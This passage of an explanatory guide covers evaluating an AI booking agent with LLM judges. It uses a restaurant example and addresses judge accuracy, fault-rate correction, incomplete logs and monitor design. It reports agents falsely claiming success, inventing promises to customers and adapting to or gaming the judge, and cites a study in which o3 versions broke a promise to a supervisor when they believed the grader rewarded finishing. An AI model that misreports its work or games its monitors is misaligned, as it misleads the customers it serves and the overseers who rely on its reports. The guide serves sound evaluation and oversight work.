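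That leaves about 89 disagreements. The average error was 0.09 points per item, or about 97 points in total, so nearly all of them must have been by a single point. In the most common disagreement, the people gave a 1 for partial fulfilment and the judge gave a 2. Peng and colleagues also found that judges tended to accept partial evidence in their benchmark. Dong and colleagues had told the psychologists to choose the lower score when a case was ambiguous, which may explain some of the difference.

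Dong and colleagues also had the judge score the same runs five times, and it gave the same score every time on 94.8% of items. A company that tested only for consistency would therefore get a slightly higher figure than one that compared the judge with people.

### What these tests can't show about another company

Agreement between the judge and people varies a lot between applications, so a restaurant can't assume that its own judge will reach a kappa of 0.85. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone for their user, reports a kappa of 0.89 on 100 runs, while *MSI-Bench* reports 0.63.

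Agreement also varies between criteria within one test, which a single figure for the whole rubric would hide. *PsychoSafe* (2026) had a judge and two annotators score how well models refuse requests. Agreement was high on whether the reply refused at all, and lower on whether it was psychologically well grounded. On grounding, the judge scored replies an average of 0.56 points higher than one annotator and 0.94 higher than the other.

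The settings are also artificial. EVA-Bench uses simulated callers, and ClawTrack's agents work with mock services whose data never changes. Real customers change their minds mid-sentence and may write in two languages at once.

Agreement studies of this kind also can't find errors in the rubric itself, because the people in these tests used the same rubrics as the judges. If a restaurant's rubric omits the deposit, the labellers and the judge will agree that Dana's booking was fine. The restaurant will discover the missing rule only through complaints or a manager who reads logs without the rubric.

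### How many flags are real

Suppose the restaurant has tested its judge on the confirmation criterion and found that it is right about 90% of faulty runs and 90% of sound ones. It now scores 10,000 runs, of which 2% are faulty:

| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 1,160 runs, but only 180 of them (15.5%) are faulty. A manager would have to read more than six flagged logs, on average, to find one fault. As with the grounding claims, this happens because sound runs outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1.

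The remedy is to reduce false alarms. If the judge were right about 99% of sound runs, it would raise 98 false alarms instead of 980, and 65% of its flags would be real. Catching 99% of faults instead of 90%, with false alarms still at 980, would barely help, because only 17% of its flags would be real.

Having a different judge check only the flagged runs can reduce false alarms with little extra computation. If the second judge were also right 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, 62% of the remaining flags would be real, but it would wrongly clear 18 faults that the first judge had caught. In practice judges share many of their errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

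A pass from this judge is much more trustworthy than a flag. Only 20 of the 8,840 passed runs are faulty, or about one in 440, compared with one in 50 before judging. But those 20 are hard to find, because a random sample of 200 passed logs would contain fewer than one on average.

### Recovering the true fault rate

If the manager reads the judge's results as a fault rate, the worker seems to fail 11.6% of the time, almost six times the true figure. The test results make it possible to correct this. Let r be the true fault rate, s the share of faulty runs that the judge fails, and t the share of sound runs that it passes. The share of runs that the judge flags, f, consists of real faults and false alarms:

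f = r × s + (1 − r)(1 − t)

Solving for r gives

r = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the restaurant, that is (0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80, or 2%.

The formula comes from work on medical screening in the 1970s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval. The paper shows that the formula still works when the labelled logs contain a different share of faults from the live ones, so a company can use a test set with extra faults. The formula requires s and t to be the same in both sets of logs.

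The correction is unreliable when faults are rare. Suppose the restaurant measured t on 200 sound logs. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so t could plausibly be anywhere from 85.8% to 94.2%. The corrected fault rate is −3.4% at the low end of that range and 6.8% at the high end. Even with 10,000 judged runs, the restaurant therefore can't tell whether the worker almost never skips confirmation or skips it in about one run out of fifteen.

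Reading logs by hand works better here. If a person read 200 random live logs and found four faults, the confidence interval for the fault rate would be about 0.8% to 5%. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point, a person would need to read about 750 random logs. The corrected judge would need more than 5,000 labelled sound logs for the same precision.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's scores gives a better estimate of the fault rate than simply counting the hand labels. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both runs with faults and runs without them, it does so only if the fault rate is between 17% and 83%. They also tested seven judges on votes about which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough to beat hand labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

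A company can also combine the two methods. It labels a random sample of live logs, takes the fault rate in that sample, and adjusts it according to how the judge's flag rate on all logs differs from its flag rate on the sample:

r = (fault rate in the sample) + λ × (flag rate on all logs − flag rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), PPI++, a version of this method, was the most dependable of those compared. When the judge is poor, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate falls back on the hand labels. The correction formula, in the same situation, divides by a number close to zero and becomes very unstable.

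For the restaurant's judge, the best λ is only about 0.15. Even with unlimited judged logs, 200 hand labels would then give an estimate about as precise as 228 would without the judge. If the judge correctly passed 99% of sound runs, the same 200 labels would be as precise as about 470. Until its false-alarm rate is down to 1%, the restaurant should use the judge to find faults and a random hand-read sample to estimate how common they are.

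### When the worker changes

A judge's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it is judging. Fiedler had two judge models mark answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions in multiple subjects, and scored each judge's accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma's.

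This was enough to reverse the comparison. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same values of s and t increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate values for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

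These were small models answering exam questions, and the judges were unusually poor at biology. But a much smaller change in the error rates of a restaurant's judge could still mislead the manager. Suppose a new worker still skips confirmation in 2% of runs, but writes in a chattier style that raises the judge's false alarms from 10% to 12%. The judge now flags 13.6% of runs. With the old values of s and t, the corrected fault rate is about 4.5%, so the manager concludes that the new worker skips confirmation more than twice as often as the old one.

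Testing a new judge or a reworded criterion only requires running the judge on the logs people have already labelled, but a new worker produces new logs, so people have to label a new set.

Fiedler recommends stating whether a result is raw or corrected, where the labelled examples came from, how many there were, and how accurate the judge was on them, with confidence intervals. If the judge is poor, the report should make a weaker claim, and nobody should choose a method because it gives the most favourable number. For the restaurant, a weekly entry might read: "The judge flagged 11.6% of 10,000 runs as failing on confirmation. On 50 faulty and 200 sound logs from the current worker, it was right about 90% of the time for each group. The corrected rate is 2%, but anything from 0% to 7% is plausible."

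### Ten must-pass criteria

With five must-pass criteria that each wrongly failed 4% of sound runs, about 18% of sound runs failed at least one. If the rubric grows to ten criteria at 5% each, again with independent errors, the share becomes

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

To keep that figure at 10%, each criterion could wrongly fail only about 1% of sound runs.

The judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A long, confusing log may lead it to wrongly fail a run on several criteria at once, so the errors affect fewer runs. If the judge wrongly failed the same 5% of sound runs on all ten criteria, the total would still be 5%. The company can measure the actual rate by counting how many sound runs in its test set fail at least one must-pass criterion, and it should report this figure beside the rates for each criterion.

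### Block, ask a person or only record

What the software should do with a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be real and what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of flags that are real, M the cost of letting a faulty action through, F the cost of blocking a sound one, and H the cost of having a person check. The expected cost per flag is

- q × M if the software only records the flag,
- (1 − q) × F if it blocks the action,
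- H if it asks a person who always decides correctly.

Blocking has a lower expected loss than recording when q is greater than F / (F + M). Asking a person has the lowest expected loss of the three when q is between H / M and 1 − H / F.

The table applies this to three kinds of flag, all with q = 15.5% and H = £5. The other costs are invented. M should be whatever remains after the restaurant has put things right, since a recorded fault can still prompt an apology or a refund.

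| Flag | M | F | Record | Block | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed table for six | £40 | £2 | £6.21 | £1.69 | £5 | Block |
| Unconfirmed prepayment for a party of twenty | £200 | £60 | £31.03 | £50.69 | £5 | Ask |
| Curt reply | £1 | £2 | £0.16 | £1.69 | £5 | Record |

The software should block an ordinary unconfirmed booking even though five out of six such flags are false, because a wrong block only makes the worker ask Dana one more question. The threshold for that row is 2 / 42, or about 5%. For the large party, a wrong block might send the organiser to another restaurant, so it's worth paying someone to check the flag first. Checking the curt reply isn't worth anyone's time, and the manager can read about it in the weekly figures.

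The table assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses a share h of the real faults, asking costs H + q × h × M. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If the restaurant's reviewer caught the same share of faults, asking about the large party would cost £31.81, slightly more than recording the flag. The restaurant should therefore also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a known fault to the queue.

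The company should estimate q from its own flags, separately for each criterion. If the judge votes three times, unanimous fails will probably be real more often than split ones, so the company can respond to the two groups differently. It should also recalculate q when the worker improves. If unconfirmed bookings fell from 2% of runs to 0.5%, only about 4% of the same judge's flags would be real, below the 5% threshold. It would then be slightly cheaper to stop blocking ordinary bookings, unless the company can first reduce the judge's false alarms.

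## What a judge that reads only the log can miss

The people who label test logs read the same logs as the judge, so they can't catch a fault that the logs don't show. If `create_booking` returns success but the reservation system loses Dana's table, the judge and both labellers will accept line 4 as proof of the booking. The restaurant will find out when the party of six arrives on Friday evening.

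The judge also misses some faults that do appear in the log. A stronger model may catch more of these, but no model can tell that Dana's table is missing when the log records a success.

### The log is incomplete or wrong

To catch false success messages, ordinary code searches the reservation system for Dana's table after each booking and adds the result to the log. It shouldn't rely on the reply from `create_booking`, because that reply may be false.

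Some actions never reach the log. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that tamper protection can show that nobody altered a log, but not that the log is complete. In one experiment, an agent had a batch tool that ran many operations as a script in one call. The agent performed 86% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, and two of the three logs recorded each script as one call. If a restaurant's worker had such a tool, code that looked for `create_booking` calls would miss every booking made by a script.

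A second, independent record makes it possible to estimate how many actions are missing from both. If the log contains n₁ write actions, the reservation system shows n₂ and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With 80 actions in the log, 60 in the system and 50 in both, the estimated total is 96. The two records together contain 90 different actions, so about six are probably missing from both.

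Theodoro tested a version of this method by shutting down and restarting the programs that forward an agent's logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks (another 23 failed and were excluded). Without the record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of those 277 runs. A second copy of the log is therefore a poor substitute for checking the reservation system.

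The final state also missed about 40% of the actions in these runs, mostly because later actions had overwritten or undone them. The estimate assumes that an action missing from the log is as likely as any other to show up in the final state. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly any wider, so the problem couldn't be detected from the result.

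If a restaurant has one reservation system, an easier option is for the system to number every change it makes and for code to check for numbers missing from the log. This works as long as every change goes through that system.

The log can also record a call without the details the judge needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database call recorded without its arguments or the data it returned. If the log shows `create_booking` without a time, the judge can't tell whether the worker booked the right slot, and it may guess. Code should check that every call has its arguments and its result before the log goes to the judge.

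The log can also omit entries or put them in the wrong order, which makes it harder to tell whether the user confirmed an action before the agent took it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a transcript rebuilt after a restart may omit a call or show it without an answer. When several programs are involved, the order of the entries is also weak evidence of what led to what. To check whether Dana said yes before the booking was made, the restaurant can compare the times recorded in the chat and reservation systems, provided the two clocks agree.

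Software can also attach a result to the wrong call. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, found this error in their own labels for τ-bench logs when they compared the labels with a second, independently written version of the code. Their original code matched calls to results by identifier, but most of the logs reuse identifiers, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. When they instead matched each call with the result that followed it, the number of runs in which the agent charged or refunded more than $100 rose from 64 to 79, and five other violation counts rose by 1 to 7.

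The same mistake could occur in a log where the worker tries 18:30, gets an error and then books 19:30. If both calls have the same identifier, the judge may see the error beside the successful booking. Code can prevent this by giving every call its own identifier and rejecting any log that contains duplicate identifiers.

### The judge believes the worker

A worker may tell Dana that her table is booked when the log contains no successful booking. GroundEval's two judges accepted an agent's account of a search it hadn't made. They had no log to check it against, but judges that have the log can make the same mistake.

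*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 τ²-bench runs by agents from eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 ended in the wrong state. The agent's last message claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. Advani suggests that agents make fewer false claims in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer can independently check the state of the phone, though these tasks also differ in other ways.

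Five judge models then had to distinguish the false claims from real successes. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when it had the full task specification.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of success. This is probably part of the reason, because runs with such language got much higher completion scores whether or not they succeeded. But even with a prompt that left out the agent's last message, the judges scored no higher than 0.65. Some failures may also have been hard to recognise, because software labelled a failed run as a false success if its last message claimed completion. That could include a run in which the agent changed the wrong booking and accurately reported the change.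 The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to correct this leniency by learning a rubric from true outcomes. They used 85 τ-bench logs for learning and another 26 to choose between versions of the rubric. The procedure repeats these steps:

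1. The judge scores a few logs with the current rubric. The first rubric is a general one written by hand.
2. Software compares each verdict with the true outcome, which comes from the benchmark's database.
3. A model reads the logs that the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and revises the rubric. It has to describe evidence that is visible in a log.
4. The judge scores the 26 other logs with the new rubric, and software records how often it matches the true outcomes.

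After about 200 judgments, Quinn and colleagues kept the version that scored best on the 26 logs. It matched 20 of the outcomes, while the handwritten rubric matched 17. The five criteria in the version they kept cover checking the customer's identity, verifying the order, fulfilling the request with the user's explicit confirmation, using tools without errors and communicating clearly.

They then tested both rubrics on 62 logs from tasks that had played no part in the learning:

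| | Handwritten rubric | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the judge passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| Successful runs that the judge passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In one of the three runs that only the learned rubric caught, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change.

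Quinn and colleagues write that the learned rubric passed failed runs "roughly half as often", but the number fell from 9 to 6, a reduction of one third. The difference in overall agreement wasn't statistically significant. A pass also meant very little under either rubric, since six of the eight runs that passed under the learned one had failed. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, the number of failed runs that the judge passed fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. These results all come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted as both agent and judge.

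The idea is still worth trying at a restaurant, which finds out whether a table existed when the guests arrive. Showing the judge some labelled examples may not be enough. When Quinn and colleagues added four examples to the handwritten rubric, the judge passed 17 of the 52 failed runs. Outcome checks miss skipped confirmations, so a rubric learned from outcomes can't be relied on to catch them, and people have to label them instead.

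A more direct remedy is to give the judge facts that code has already established. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that review files. Its judge gets the agent's report and a code-generated list of the files whose contents the agent did and didn't see, then decides whether the report claims more than the agent read. For the restaurant, code could list the successful write actions at the top of the judge's prompt. If the worker tells Dana that her table is booked but the list is empty, the judge can see the contradiction in its prompt.

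Text other than the worker's account can also mislead the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) illustrates that a false statement in what the judge reads can sway its verdict even when the evidence contradicts that statement.

### The judge overlooks what is in the log

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how well judges find faults whose exact location is known. The test used a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script produced correct runs, and software made each faulty run by planting a single fault in a copy of a correct one. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. One judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, read the whole log and was told to check every step. Mohammadi also wrote an eight-rule checker in ordinary code.

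| Planted fault | Judge: flagged | Code: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order again instead of the policy | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| It looks up the policy for an invented product | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| It pays a refund without checking eligibility | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| It refunds the wrong amount | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| It stops before finishing | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| It adds an invented promise to the reply | 9 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
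| None | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The judge was excellent at checking the agent's actions but poor at checking its message to the customer, even though the message was in the log. In one run, the agent ended its reply by telling the customer it had also cancelled a subscription, though no earlier line mentioned this. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Running the judge three times and taking the majority vote didn't help, because in most of the misses none of the three votes flagged the unsupported claim.

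The invented promises came from only four sentences. The judge caught one of them, about a voucher, all eight times, and the other three once in 42 runs, so its detection rate for invented promises in general could be quite different. But the false promise in line 5 of Dana's log is this kind of fault, which is a good reason to check the message claim by claim in a separate call, though Mohammadi didn't test that approach.

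A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs. It also flagged all 100 correct ones. Anyone who tested it only on faults would have thought it the better judge. Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

The smaller judge flagged faulty versions about as often as the correct originals. Another judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. On the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the correct originals just as often.

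Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. When a language model ran the support desk instead of the script, the code found 13 faulty runs out of 60, and all 13 had stopped too early. In a later run of the experiment, the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine faults that a company could plant in its own logs to test a judge. They include a call to an invented tool, a wrong argument and an altered tool result. In Dana's log, the worker might call a `reserve_parking` tool that doesn't exist, book for four instead of six, or receive a list of free tables in which 19:30 has become 20:30. KC reports no detection rates for any of the nine faults, so the paper doesn't show how well judges catch them.

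It reports results by language only for written answers. KC took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them, for example by deleting sentences or changing numbers. KC then had Qwen2.5-7B choose between the original and damaged versions, presenting each pair in both orders.

| Language | Chose the original | Made the same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
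| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

With only ten answers per language, the differences between the first three languages could easily be noise, but Swahili is far enough behind to be a concern. A restaurant that serves customers in several languages should plant the same faults in logs in each language.

Larger judges can find most of the errors that people find. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a set of specialised judges, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, to check an agent's goals, plans and actions (hence "GPA"). One checked only tool calls, for example, and another checked whether the agent kept to its plan. People had marked 281 errors in 59 logs from a research agent. Together, the specialised judges caught 267 (95%), compared with 154 for an earlier general-purpose judge, and they pointed to the right place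 in the log for 241 (86%). Of the 14 errors they missed, 11 were minor and three were of medium importance.

These results are encouraging, but the 95% covers only errors that people had noticed. The figures also don't measure how often the judges flagged sound steps. Jia and colleagues calculated each judge's precision on the same 281 errors, so a flag counts against a judge only if the error belonged to another judge's category. Given the example of Mohammadi's smaller judge, a company should want to know the rate of false alarms on sound steps before it copies the design.

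A bigger judge model won't necessarily solve the problem. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which contains 3,808 tool-calling tasks, accuracy on hard queries levelled off at 77–82% for judges of every size when they had no correct answer to compare with.

### Faults that the rubric or a single log can't show

Suppose a customer mentions a nut allergy while booking. The worker confirms the time and the deposit, gets a yes and makes the booking, but never tells the kitchen about the allergy. The run passes all seven of the restaurant's criteria because none covers passing on information that the staff need. A person who reads a random sample of logs without the rubric might notice the omission. The restaurant can then add a criterion and rerun the judge on the old logs.

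Other faults appear only when somebody compares several runs. If the policy allows one goodwill voucher per customer, and Dana gets one in each of three conversations, each log looks fine on its own. The judge could catch this if it had all three logs, but it doesn't need to, since code can count vouchers by customer. Unequal treatment is harder to find because each refusal may have a plausible reason. If the worker refuses 8% of requests written in poor English and 4% of the others, the pattern is visible only across many runs.

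The log also can't show what the customer understood. The worker writes "there's a deposit of £10 a head", and Dana says yes, thinking it means £10 for the table. The judge passes the run because nothing in the log is wrong and the details, the yes and the booking appear in the right order.

The log may also not show what the customer saw. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a log can record a travel booking without showing that the traveller saw the final fare or the cancellation terms before the purchase. The restaurant can fix this by recording the text that appeared on the customer's screen, but it shouldn't store everything, because detailed logs create privacy risks.

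Finding misunderstandings requires asking the customers. The restaurant could send a short summary after each booking, with the total deposit in pounds and an easy way to cancel, and phone a few of the people who cancel within the hour. Stating the total before the customer agrees would prevent many of these misunderstandings.

### The worker adapts to the judge

In a revision loop, the worker adapts to the judge's feedback during a run. Its model stays the same, so the effect ends with the run unless somebody copies the feedback into the worker's instructions.

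The loop can still let more faults through, because each new attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose the judge misses a certain fault with probability m, and the worker rewrites its message up to k − 1 times without fixing it. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that a faulty message eventually passes is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

With m = 10% and three gradings, that is about 27%. The figure is lower if the worker sometimes fixes the fault, or if the judge detects it every time. The company can measure the effect by having people label the final messages of runs that failed the first grading and passed a later one. The log contains every draft and all the feedback, so this adaptation is easy to study.

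A company might use the judge's verdicts to train the worker, either by rewarding it for runs that the judge passes or by training it on a collection of such runs. If the judge tends to overlook the worker's failure to mention a deposit, the worker can learn that it needn't mention deposits, and it will carry that habit into later conversations, including those no judge reads.

Training can also teach a model to care about the grader's preferences in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse.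 Each copy then got a coding task that it couldn't complete without a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these results:

| Saved version | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
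| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. These versions never went to customers, and the size of the effect varied between tasks. But Højmark and colleagues count any monitor that watches a working agent as a grader, and a restaurant's judge is such a monitor. A worker with this tendency might confirm bookings carefully where it expects the judge to look and take less care elsewhere.

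This is much harder to detect than adaptation in a loop. As long as the judge rewards the right behaviour, a worker whose goal is the judge's approval produces the same logs as one that follows its instructions. The worker's written reasoning isn't enough to tell the two apart, because it is an incomplete record of how a model decides.

The best available remedy is to keep one check out of both the feedback loop and the training. This check can be a random sample of runs labelled by people, or the comparison with the reservation system. If the judge's pass rate rises but the fault rate in the hand-labelled sample stays the same, the worker has probably learned to pass the judge's checks without serving customers any better.

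### Which check suits which fault

| Fault | Best check | How it works at the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Booking without a yes | Judge, then code | The judge finds the offer and the yes; code checks that both came before the call. |
| Wrong date, time or party size | Judge, then code | The judge extracts what the customer asked for; code compares it with the call. |
| False or invented promise | Judge | A separate call checks each claim against the retrieved policy. |
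| Unsuitable tone | Judge | It scores a sample of messages, and the manager follows the average. |
| Repeated booking call after a timeout | Code | It looks for a lookup between the failed call and the retry. |
| Claim of a booking that the worker never made | Code, then judge | Code lists the successful write actions; the judge compares the message with the list. |
| Result attached to the wrong call | Code | It rejects logs with duplicate identifiers. |
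| Action missing from the log | Real system state | Code compares the reservation system's numbered changes with the log. |
| Success message for a booking that doesn't exist | Real system state | Code looks up the reservation after the call. |
| Outdated policy page | Person | The manager compares the page with the restaurant's current terms. |
| Fault that no criterion covers | Person | Somebody reads random logs without the rubric. |
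| Too many vouchers for one customer | Code | It counts them across all conversations. |
| Yes without understanding | Person | Staff ask a sample of customers what they thought they had agreed to. |
| Worker that has adapted to the judge | Person and real system state | People label runs that the company never uses for feedback or training, and code compares bookings with the reservation system. |
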